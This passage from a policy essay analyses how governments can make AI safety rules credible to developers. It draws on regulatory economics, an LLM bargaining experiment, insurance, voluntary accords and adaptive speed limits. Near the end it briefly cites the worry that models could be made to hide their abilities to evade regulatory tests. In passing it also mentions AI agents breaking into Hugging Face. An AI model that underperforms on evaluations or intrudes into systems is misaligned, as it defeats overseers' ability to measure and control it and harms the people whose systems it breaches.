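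The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million. If skipping the safety work saved that company $300 million, the maximum EU fine would deter it as long as it saw more than a 50 percent chance of having to pay. California would have to prove at least 300 violations to offset the same saving.

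Formally repealing the EU's power to fine is fairly hard, because the Commission has to propose the change and both Parliament and the member states' governments have to accept it, though they changed the high-risk duties this way in about eight months. But the Commission alone decides whether to open a case against a developer, so it could leave the maximum fine at 3 percent and never impose one.

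### Giving the decision to someone stricter

A government that expects to be tempted to loosen a rule can give the decision to someone who is less tempted. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, analyzes this approach for central banks. A government has reason to allow unexpected inflation because it can raise employment for a while, but people come to expect this, and the country ends up with the inflation and no extra jobs. Rogoff shows that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. But when a large shock hits the economy, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, this banker does too little to steady employment. Rogoff therefore concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

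The earlier example of secure networks shows how this could work for AI. Once developers have built the networks, the public expects 4 billion dollars of harm under a loose test. Under a strict one it expects 2 billion of harm and 3 billion of delay. A regulator that shares the public's priorities will loosen the test. Now suppose the regulator counts every dollar of harm as $w$ dollars. It keeps the strict test if

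$$2w + 3 < 4w,$$

that is, if $w$ is above 1.5. If developers can foresee this, and the strict test makes the investment worthwhile, they build the networks. The public's total cost is then 5 billion instead of the 8 billion it would bear under a strict test with no investment.

But suppose that delay comes to cost 5 billion, as in the bond example, so that loosening the test saves the public 3 billion. A regulator keeps the test only if its weight is above 2.5. A regulator with a weight of 2 therefore loosens it, while one with a weight of 3 keeps it even though the public would gain from loosening it. So the government needs a regulator that is stricter than the public, but not too strict, and it cannot easily measure how strict a candidate will be.

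Changing the regulator's goal may work better than appointing an unusually strict regulator. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, in a theoretical economy where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next, a central bank with a suitably low inflation target can remove the excess inflation without the extra swings in output and employment that Rogoff's banker causes. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a legal limit on the risk an AI model may pose, set slightly below the level legislators would actually accept. But this would require measuring that risk, and no existing measure is as reliable as a price index.

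Delegation also depends on politicians leaving the regulator alone. Rogoff assumes that a legislature can give up control at least for a while. But once companies and workers have set prices and wages expecting low inflation, legislators will want looser money and may press the central banker to provide it. Binder's 2018 study found that, on average, about 10 percent of central banks face political pressure, and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. The causation could run both ways, since governments may press central banks more when inflation is already high.

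A regulator can also be less independent in practice than in law. The British government merged its separate electricity and gas regulators into one agency over the electricity regulator's objections. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, use this case to argue that an agency cannot resist a government that also controls the legislature. They expect truly independent agencies mainly where different parties or branches share power, because no single group can then easily punish an agency for its decisions.

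Critics also object that independence shields regulators from voters too well. Unelected officials would decide which products reach the public, and voters who disagreed could not remove them. This objection is more serious for AI than for monetary policy. Anyone can compare a central bank's record with published prices, but an AI regulator that prevented a disaster would have no visible evidence of it, and one that blocked harmless models might look just as successful.

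A legislature can answer part of the objection by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and leaving the agency to judge whether a given model stays within it. It can also keep the power to overrule the agency in an open vote. Keeping that power weakens the promise to developers, but an open vote lets voters see who is responsible if the promise is broken.

### Telephone companies and their governments

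Telephone and water companies are especially exposed to hold-up. As Spiller and Tommasi point out, nearly all their customers are also voters, so governments are tempted to hold prices down once the cables or pipes are in place. A government can do this without seizing anything. In 1999 the water company Azurix paid almost $440 million to run a large water system in the Province of Buenos Aires. By its account, the province then refused price adjustments it had promised and imposed a subsidy without compensation. In 2001 Azurix decided to hand back the concession and take the dispute to international arbitration.

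In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that the industry could perform satisfactorily under a wide range of procedures, as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. Governments could become credible even in unpromising conditions, though this sometimes required inflexible rules, and in some cases public ownership may have been the only workable arrangement. Five countries are too few to show how much each restraint contributed. AI developers are less exposed to arbitrary decisions than telephone companies, because voters follow safety tests less closely than their phone bills.

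A restraint that works in one country may fail in another. American presidents seldom control Congress completely, so legislators have been reluctant to give officials broad discretion. Congress requires agencies to announce proposed rules, consider comments and defend their decisions in court. Spiller and Tommasi argue that judges are bolder when rival politicians share power, because those politicians rarely agree to reverse a ruling or punish the court.

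Court review can protect a safety rule from repeal. In 1983, after the insurance company State Farm sued, the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency had not given adequate reasons for dropping its requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. But American courts rarely order an agency to enforce a rule in a particular case, so officials who want a looser rule may find it easier to leave the existing one unenforced than to repeal it.

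In Britain one party usually controls both Parliament and the government, so it could rewrite any such procedure. The Conservative governments of the 1980s therefore used a contract when they sold British Telecom to private investors. This contract was the company's licence, which set out how the regulator could control its prices, and British courts have a strong tradition of upholding contracts. If the company refused an amendment, the regulator could impose it only with the support of a separate competition authority.

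*Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) also describes several weaker supports. The government had spread the company's shares among many owners. Senior civil servants kept their posts when ministers changed, and governments usually published a report before major policy changes, which gave opponents time to organise. Investment in the sector jumped, but Spiller and Vogelsang concede that a run of Conservative election victories may have reassured investors too. Those victories also meant that the licence was never tested by a long period of hostile government.

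Licences are credible because they are rigid, but that rigidity can delay useful changes. In 1988 Jamaica gave Cable & Wireless a monopoly over telephone services. When mobile phones made competition practical, the government had to negotiate with the company to admit competitors, and the first arrived only in 2001. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, nevertheless regard Jamaica's system as a reasonable second-best answer to the country's political conditions. Earlier licences, issued under a 1966 law, had completely failed to restrain its regulators. Spiller and Tommasi stress that a licence has to spell out what the regulator may do and that courts have to treat it as a contract.

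A government could write its AI safety test into each developer's licence for, say, five years. This would protect developers well against sudden tightening. But if a new danger appeared in the second year, the government would have to use public money to buy each developer's consent to a harder test.

The licence would do much less to prevent loosening. British Telecom's veto mattered because the company and the government wanted opposite things. An AI developer with high yearly compliance costs might gladly agree to a softer test. Its better-prepared rival would lose from the change but could not veto an amendment to another company's licence. To protect that rival, the government would have to promise in the rival's own licence to hold every other developer to the same test, and to pay damages if it did not.

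### Contracts that the parties can renegotiate

Even a well-written contract may fail to encourage investment if one side can push for new terms once the other has spent its money. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. A seller could adapt a product to suit one buyer. This cost the seller 8 euros and raised the product's value to the buyer from 10 to 22 euros. In the game, no court could verify whether the seller had adapted the product, so the price could not depend on it. Hoppe and Schmitz compared four arrangements:

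1. Without a contract, the buyer sees whether the seller has adapted the product and then names a price. The buyer can then offer almost nothing, so a seller that foresees this hold-up does not adapt.
2. Under a fixed price, the sale takes place at 15 euros whatever the seller does, so the seller saves its 8 euros.
3. Under an option contract, the buyer may buy at 15 euros or walk away for good. It will buy only if the product is worth more than 15, so the seller has to adapt to make the sale. The seller then earns 7.
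4. Under a renegotiable option, the buyer may let the option lapse and offer a new price. In theory it will offer almost nothing, just as it would without a contract, so the seller again has no reason to adapt.

In 2026 two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played a version of the game with amounts in thousands of dollars. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth arrangement, in which the rules gave 15 as a common price but didn't require anyone to use it. The table shows the share of pairs in which the seller invested, counting pairs where anyone refused to take part as not investing.

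| Arrangement | What theory predicts | Human pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| Non-binding reference price | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Option | Investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | No investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

People invested considerably more under the renegotiable option than without a contract, although the buyer could set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point. A buyer who has agreed to 15 may feel that offering 1 is unfair, and the seller may count on that feeling. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, also found experimentally that an initial contract has a highly significant effect on renegotiation.

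The AI buyers showed no such restraint. Yao and colleagues asked them separately what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, and they offered at most $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change any investment result. All 48 sellers whose option price was so low that the buyer would buy the product even unadapted chose not to adapt it, so the sellers were not simply adapting whenever they had a firm option.

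The human and AI results come from different set-ups, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The players met only once and had no reputation to protect. But the AI result may be the more cautious basis for a developer's planning. A company that uses lawyers, financial models and perhaps AI agents to decide on a 300-million-dollar project may trust the other side's sense of fairness less than the human sellers did.

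Like the buyer, a government making an AI rule can propose new terms once the developer has paid for the safety work. An agreement to keep a safety test for five years gives the developer little protection if the government can let it lapse in the second year and the developer has no better choice than to accept the new terms.

Governments can still make useful contracts. The buyer in the experiment lost nothing by letting the option lapse, but a government that would owe damages can escape them only if the developer agrees, and the developer can refuse any offer worth less than the damages. A government also deals with the same developers again when it announces its next rule.

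The results under the fixed price support the earlier point that a payment to developers has to depend on the safety work. Sellers received 15 euros whether or not they adapted the product, and pairs invested even less often than they did without a contract.

### Paying damages for a loosened rule

In the running example, damages of 400 million dollars would fully compensate the developer if the rule were loosened. Damages should not exceed 600 million, because the developer earns that much more if the rule lasts. Above that amount, it would profit from repeal and might start lobbying for it.

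Compensation can also encourage companies to make poor investments. Suppose extra testing equipment costs 200 million dollars and would bring a developer 240 million if the rule lasted, but nothing if it ended. If the rule has a 75 percent chance of lasting, the expected income is 180 million, so the equipment is a bad investment. But if the government promises to refund whatever the developer has spent when the rule ends, the developer has a 75 percent chance of gaining 40 million and no risk of a loss, so it buys the equipment. If the government later drops the rule because new research shows that the test was useless, taxpayers pay the 200 million.

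A fixed payment avoids this problem. If the government owes 400 million dollars to any developer that has completed an agreed list of safety work, the developer gets no more by spending extra, so it leaves the equipment alone. Somebody then has to decide what goes on the list and check that the work is real. The government could also exclude repeals that follow from particular research findings, but it would have to name those findings in advance.

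A contract that pays damages when a rule is repealed pays nothing when the government quietly stops inspecting, unless it also defines a minimum level of enforcement. Foreign companies sometimes have a further remedy, because a treaty between their home country and the host country may protect their investments. Spiller and Tommasi note that such treaties can make breaking a contract expensive. But a government might find it hard to explain to voters why a foreign developer receives compensation for a loosened safety rule and a domestic one does not.

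### Auditors, lawsuits and insurers

Private parties can keep some pressure on developers when officials lose interest. For instance, if a law lets injured people sue over violations, an agency cannot end enforcement by declining to bring cases. SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so it lacks this protection.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. An audit report that records a violation makes it harder for officials to claim they didn't know about it, though an auditor cannot stop a legislature from repealing a rule. The late start is a weakness because most of the AI rules that governments have loosened had not yet taken effect. The value of the audits also depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, who may become complacent like the private regulators in Bova and colleagues' model.

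Insurers have their own money at stake. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance makes companies safer, given that an insured company has less to lose from an accident. An insurer can counter this by inspecting companies, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish companies for such accidents.

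One reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 50 billion dollars has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 500 billion dollars of damage, and could halve that chance for 40 million a year. The precaution would save the public an average of 250 million a year, but the developer only 25 million. If the law required the developer to insure against a further 50 billion dollars of damage, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would also cut the premium by 25 million. The developer would then save 50 million a year by spending 40 million.

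Insurers do not always behave this way. Trout cites earlier critics who found that some insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout proposes a narrow legal mandate that would lead a few large developers to share one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally one they own jointly. A developer could not use an insurer it had set up only for itself. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but if the developers owned it, it might also lobby for them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but says the company did not fund the research.

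If developers had to carry liability insurance, their insurers would still want them to be careful after a government stopped enforcing its safety test, because the insurers would have to pay the claims. But insurers would face claims only if courts held developers liable, and a legislature can limit that liability. It can also repeal the insurance requirement, and Trout does not expect a market for this insurance to appear without one.

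### Agreements that developers choose to join

Developers might also bind one another. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model pairs of companies racing to dominate a market with AI. Each company can take safety precautions, which cost a little and slow it down, or skip them. The winner earns a large prize, but a company that skips the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

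Suppose skipping the precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and gives it a 60 percent chance of disaster. With the paper's values, and leaving out some small running costs and profits, a company's average earnings per round are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50. If $s$ is the relative speed of an unsafe company and $r$ its chance of disaster, companies would be better off if all were safe but tend to become unsafe when

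$$1 - \frac{1}{s} < r < 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

At the lower limit, two safe companies earn as much as two unsafe ones. At the upper limit, safe and unsafe companies do equally well against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With $s = 1.5$, the limits are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the companies are better off taking the risk, and punishing every unsafe company would hold back useful innovation.

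Han and colleagues then let companies agree beforehand to be safe, with the agreement taking effect only if both sign. If a company breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows that company down as punishment. A company that refuses to sign may take risks freely. However, the companies that do best in much of the middle range are safe only with a rival that has also signed, so a company that stays out faces an unsafe rival and earns 30 instead of 60.

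In the simulations, these agreements reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range for most strengths of punishment and left companies free to innovate where the risk was low. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some companies signed and then cheated.

The model counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harms outsiders, the range in which companies should be free to take risks is smaller than the formula gives. Han and colleagues also assume that an outside institution always carries out the punishment, which leaves out the possibility that a government might lose interest. When rivals punish each other instead, a change of government matters less, but competition law may restrict what they can do.

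The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no comparable sanction. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that wants looser terms needs nobody's agreement and loses only some of its reputation. In the model, a company that signed with no risk of punishment could earn 60 by cheating a safe partner, so the partner would learn very little from its signature. The Accord could still have some effect if auditors published their findings and customers cared about them, because the companies would then have something to lose.

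### Rules in several places

A developer that sells worldwide may have to satisfy California, New York and the European Union, and each can loosen only its own rules. Suppose the rules in California and the EU each have an independent 60 percent chance of lasting. The chance that at least one lasts is then 84 percent.

This reassures a prepared developer only if one surviving rule is enough to hold back its rivals everywhere. One rule may be enough if the rivals build a single model for the whole world and will not release it anywhere until it meets the strictest rule. If they can sell the model in America while withholding it from Europe, each rule protects only the developer's income from the market that rule covers. The developer then keeps 60 percent of its advantage on average, still less than the 67 percent it needs.

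The two chances are not fully independent either, because the same companies lobby both governments. Congress could also override California's and New York's laws with a single statute. It cannot override EU law, although critics of the EU's delays believe pressure from Washington contributed to them.

Overlapping rules are most useful when the same work satisfies all of them, as it largely does in New York and California. If each government demands its own tests and reports, the developer has to pay for each set, and any one government can make part of that work worthless.

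## Can rules adapt to new evidence and still be believed?

Measures that make a rule hard to loosen usually make it hard to correct as well. This matters more for AI than for telephone prices, because AI may change a good deal between when a government announces a safety test and when the test starts. If officials cannot change the test, it may miss dangerous models or hold back harmless ones. But if they can change it whenever they like, a developer has little reason to spend 300 million dollars preparing for it.

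### The case for flexible rules

SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that this threshold made sense when the legislature passed the bill but was more or less obsolete by January 2025. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model, apparently spending less than 6 million dollars on the final training run for its base version. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. For a developer that had prepared for SB 1047, the outdated threshold would have been much like a loosened rule, since rivals that trained their models more cheaply could have ignored the bill's requirements.

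Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition regularly. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met, and rules that require developers to reduce risks but let them choose how. More broadly, they would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the government's ability to write good ones later. Hiring experts and learning to test models take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

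In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives the EU's AI Act as another example of rules that trailed the technology. EU lawmakers first concentrated on systems built for particular uses, but developers then turned to general-purpose models. Lawmakers added thresholds for the computing power used in training, but developers then began to get better results by using more computing power when a model runs. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI rules, but he supports transparency requirements, which are useful however the technology develops. Both pieces appeared before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so waiting may now look riskier than it did when they were written.

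Rigid limits can also reassure companies. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost limit to assure startups that the law would not apply to them. Under the flexible version, a startup would have had to trust an agency not to extend the law later.

Developers that have prepared for a rule worry about the opposite, that officials will use their discretion to loosen it under pressure. The abandoned federal reporting rule shows how easily this can happen. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to email the government every few months, and the companies had not objected to the basic idea. The next administration was still able to drop it without asking Congress.

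Winter and Bullock accept that officials may abuse flexible powers, and want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Supervision should help restrain an agency that is too strict, but it will do less to prevent looser rules if Callander is right that elected politicians can often get away with neglecting safety.

### A speed limit that the regulator wants to keep

A rule can adapt and still be believed if it changes with the evidence in exactly the way the government will want when the evidence arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that such a rule exists under certain assumptions. In its model, a company decides how far to expand a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. People learn which it is partly by using the technology and partly by waiting, and no one can reverse an expansion. The company knows at least as much as the regulator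 but may bear less of the harm or receive more of the gains than society does.

Some invented figures illustrate the regulator's problem. Suppose the company can expand a technology to any scale from 0 to 10 over two years. Each unit of scale brings the public 1 billion dollars a year if the technology is safe and costs the public 2 billion a year if it is dangerous. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe. Using it at a scale of at least 1 in the first year reveals whether it is safe before the second year begins. Without any use, its safety remains unknown.

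| Plan | Expected benefit in year one | Expected benefit in year two | Total, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then expand to 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expand to 10 at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expand to 1, then to 10 only if it is safe | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The public does best with a small start. But a company that receives all the benefit and bears only a quarter of the harm expects 11 billion from expanding to 10 immediately and 7.4 billion from starting small, so it will not start small voluntarily.

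Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date $t$, the regulator sets a maximum scale $\bar{\ell}_t$, which is the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it then has. If the company's scale is $\ell_t$, its penalty is

$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar{\ell}_t, \\ +\infty & \text{if } \ell_t > \bar{\ell}_t. \end{cases}$$

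In the example, the limit is 1 in the first year, then rises to 10 if the technology proves safe and otherwise stays at 1. The regulator does not need to force a cautious company to go faster, because a company that is more willing to take risks, and at least as well informed, would stay below the limit only if it had found a reason for caution that the public would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have.

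They then ask whether the regulator will want to follow the rule later. They call a rule time-consistent if it passes the following test at every point, including points that nobody expected to reach:

1. The regulator treats all past taxes and subsidies as sunk.
2. It looks for another rule for the remaining time that would do at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and better in at least one case.
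3. It finds none.

A rule can fail this test in three ways. The company may change its behaviour now to influence what an uncommitted regulator does next. The regulator may learn that a costly precaution in the old rule guards against a danger that doesn't exist. Or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through as the technology grows.

The adaptive limit passes in the example. After good news, the regulator would choose a scale of 10, which the rule already allows. After bad news, each further unit of scale would cost the public 2 billion dollars, so the regulator would keep the limit at 1. A fixed limit of 1 for both years would fail, because after good news the regulator could gain 9 billion dollars by lifting it.

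Suppose instead that the regulator keeps the adaptive limit but also pays the company more as it nears the limit. A company that privately discovers a danger might then expand anyway to collect the money. Once the regulator has made the earlier payments, it does better to stop rewarding expansion so that the company stops sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this argument to show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain adaptive limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and as robust as possible.

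This avoids Kydland and Prescott's problem partly because the company in the model never pays for safety work and only chooses how fast to expand. The sunk payments in the definition are taxes and subsidies. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which people find ways to reduce the harm over time, but how quickly they do so does not depend on what the company spends. The result therefore supports a promise about the pace of development more than a promise to reward safety investment. If one developer paid for research showing that a technology was safe, and the government then raised the limit for everyone, that developer's rivals would benefit without having paid.

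The example also assumes that the regulator's preferences stay the same, which elections make unlikely. A new government may not want to follow a rule that the previous one always wanted to follow. Suppose a new government takes office at the start of the first year and counts only a quarter of the harm. It will want to expand to 10 at once, for the same reason as the company, and will lift the limit before any evidence arrives.

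Lobbying could have the same effect by changing what officials want. It could also distort what they know, since AI companies run many of the tests themselves. If the company hid a bad first-year result, the regulator would raise the limit to 10, and the nine extra units would cost the public 18 billion dollars in the second year.

The assumption that expansion is irreversible fits a model whose weights anyone can download, but it fits less well when a company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it. If the company could return to zero after bad news, expanding to 10 at once would be worth $8 billion to the public, compared with $7.1 billion for a small start. The regulator would then have no reason to impose the low first-year limit.

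The limit must also be enforceable. The company in the example gains $3.6 billion by ignoring it, six times the largest fine the EU could impose on a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring, enforcement and the choice of who sets the limits to democratic deliberation.

### Promises that no government could keep

A government may make a promise in good faith, resist all lobbying and still break it because it was impossible to keep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second is a deadline for reaching each new level of AI capability, so that a rival does not take the lead. The regulator has to make both promises before it knows how much protection safety research can provide.

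Gan's scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The deadline allows 12 more months. Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research is the one at which a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. All of these numbers are assumptions.

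The conflict between the two promises follows from four steps:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about 11 days before a catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
3. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. The total is at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available.
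4. If safety research is only half as productive, the total is at least 34.4 months, which does not fit.

If $a$ is the actual productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, the regulator can keep both promises only if

$$\frac{17.2}{a} \le 30,$$

that is, if $a$ is at least about 0.57. No clever schedule can avoid this limit, because the calculation already gives every chip to safety research and leaves none for developing the more capable model.

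Gan also describes a rule that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For a year, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Gan leaves open whether any rule can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

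A developer may therefore doubt that a rule will last even if it trusts the government. Suppose it believes the government is completely sincere but sees a 40 percent chance that productivity is below 0.57, and expects the government to give up the ceiling if the two promises conflict. The ceiling then has at most a 60 percent chance of lasting, which is too low for a developer whose required belief is 67 percent.

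The government could promise less. If productivity might be half the fitted value, Gan's formula requires a ceiling of at least 0.082 a month or a deadline of at least 16.4 months, though even these might not be enough. The government could instead fix the shares of computing power that go to safety and capability research. Development would then follow a known timetable whatever the productivity, but the risk would depend on how well the safety research worked.

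Better evidence would also help. If regulators could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, they could keep both promises while losing only 4.1 percent of five-year service value. But if early safety research loses half its value as models improve, Gan's rule requires a productivity above the fitted value.

### Choosing a fixed rule with little to regret

A government that fixes the shares of computing power has to choose them before it knows how safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks for the choice that would leave the least to regret. Let $P_\theta(d)$ be the probability of catastrophe under rule $d$ if safety research works in way $\theta$, and let $P_\theta^*$ be the lowest probability the regulator could have achieved if it had known $\theta$. The regulator chooses the rule that solves

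$$\min_d \max_\theta \left[P_\theta(d) - P_\theta^*\right].$$

The difference in brackets is the regret. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works and compares 11,804 combinations of shares. The chosen rule must respect the 12-month deadline and a limit on the services customers lose in all 13 cases. With a limit of 11.5 percent of the services customers would otherwise receive during the development period, the best rule gives 50 percent of computing power to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. At full speed, safety research would get 5 percent. (These figures assume that customers can use the computing power that capability research frees when it ends.)

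The table shows five of the 13 cases. Its probabilities follow from the model's assumptions, including the 75 percent starting risk from the AI Futures Project, and are not forecasts. Gan also tests a starting risk of 25 percent when comparing ways to fund safety research.

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe under the chosen rule | Regret, in percentage points |
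|---|---|---|---|
| As in the basic scenario | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| Danger continues after development ends | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| It also advances capability and becomes more productive as computing power grows | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If danger continues after development ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe, and its regret is zero only because no other rule in the comparison would do better.

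Regret still helps in judging a promise, because it roughly measures how much a government could gain by changing the rule once it learned the truth. In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capability, regret at this service limit never exceeds 0.15 points, even under Gan's other assumptions about what customers can use. A government that found safety research half as productive as it had hoped would therefore have almost no reason to choose different shares. This is only a guide, because regret here compares rules chosen at the start rather than changes made halfway through.

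The main exception is safety research that also makes models more capable. Such research delays development less and customers lose less from it, so a regulator that knew about this benefit would require more of it. A government could write this exception into the rule from the start, so developers would know that evidence of such a benefit would tighten the rule by raising the safety share.

Political changes could matter more than most scientific discoveries here. If a new government accepted losing 34.5 percent of customer services instead of 11.5 percent, the best fixed safety share would rise from 14.5 to 30.5 percent. Choosing a rule for low regret does little to protect it from governments that disagree about how much safety is worth.

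### Three clauses for one testing rule

Imagine that the safety test applies to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, as SB 1047 would have done. The law could contain one of three clauses about changes:

- **Fixed threshold:** only the legislature can change the cost limit or the test.
- **Free revision:** an agency can change either at any time and for any reason.
- **Stated evidence:** the agency can change either only after publishing findings of a kind listed in the law, and the old rule stays in force for another six months.

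| What happens | Fixed threshold | Free revision | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models become dangerous | The test misses them until the legislature acts | The agency can include them at once | The agency can include them after six months |
| Researchers find that the test is useless | Developers must keep taking it | The agency can drop it at once | The agency can drop it after six months |
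| Companies demand a looser test without new evidence | The agency cannot agree | The agency can agree | The agency can agree only by misusing the evidence |

To compare the clauses from the developer's side, suppose there are three independent risks, with invented probabilities: a 30 percent chance that cheap models make the cost limit obsolete, a 10 percent chance that researchers find that the test is useless, and a 30 percent chance that companies put strong pressure on the agency.

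Under the fixed threshold, the developer keeps its advantage unless cheap rivals escape the test, so it has a 70 percent chance of keeping it. Under free revision, the agency updates the limit in time but gives in to pressure and drops a useless test. The developer's chance is then 63 percent (70 percent times 90 percent).

Suppose that, under the stated-evidence clause, the agency updates an obsolete limit too late in a third of cases, and companies manage to distort the evidence in a third of cases. Each risk then falls from 30 to 10 percent. With the 10 percent chance that the test is useless, the developer has about a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three problems.

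The notice period also reduces what the developer loses if the rule changes. If six more months under the old rule are worth 100 million dollars to the developer, its income after a loosening rises from 400 million to 500 million, and its required belief falls from 67 to 60 percent. It would then invest under either the fixed threshold or the stated-evidence clause, but not under free revision. The public has reason to prefer the stated-evidence clause to the fixed threshold because the clause usually lets the agency bring dangerous cheap models under the test and drop a useless test.

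These results depend on how easily companies can distort the evidence. If companies succeed in two-thirds of cases, the developer's chance falls to about 65 percent, and the developer invests only because of the notice period.

Leicht doubts that conditional rules work in practice. A condition such as "an expert panel is concerned" is too vague for companies to plan around, while developers might manipulate a precise test score by training a model to do well on that particular test, or by having it hide its abilities to avoid regulation. He also points out that politicians get little credit for passing a law that does nothing until a condition is met.

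The political objection is weaker here because the safety test starts on a known date and only later changes depend on evidence. The measurement problem remains, since developers that have not prepared would have a strong reason to produce findings that favour a looser test. The law could require that independent testers confirm such findings, and could keep the existing rule whenever the results are unclear. That would protect developers that had prepared, but would also keep some unnecessary rules for longer.

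Six months' notice could be dangerous if, for example, a new model made it easy to attack hospitals. The law could let the agency tighten the test immediately for 90 days and require it to publish its evidence before extending the change. Developers would still face some sudden restrictions, but they would know when the agency had to justify them. Loosening a test is rarely as urgent, so it could still require the full notice period.

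No legislature can list every finding that might justify changing a rule. The EU could have named missing technical standards in 2024 as a reason to postpone its high-risk duties, but the legislators who drafted SB 1047 would have found it harder to predict DeepSeek. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model avoids this problem because it knows in advance how it would respond to anything it might learn. A real agency will sometimes have good evidence that isn't on the list, and it must then either ask the legislature to change the rule or enforce a rule it no longer believes in.
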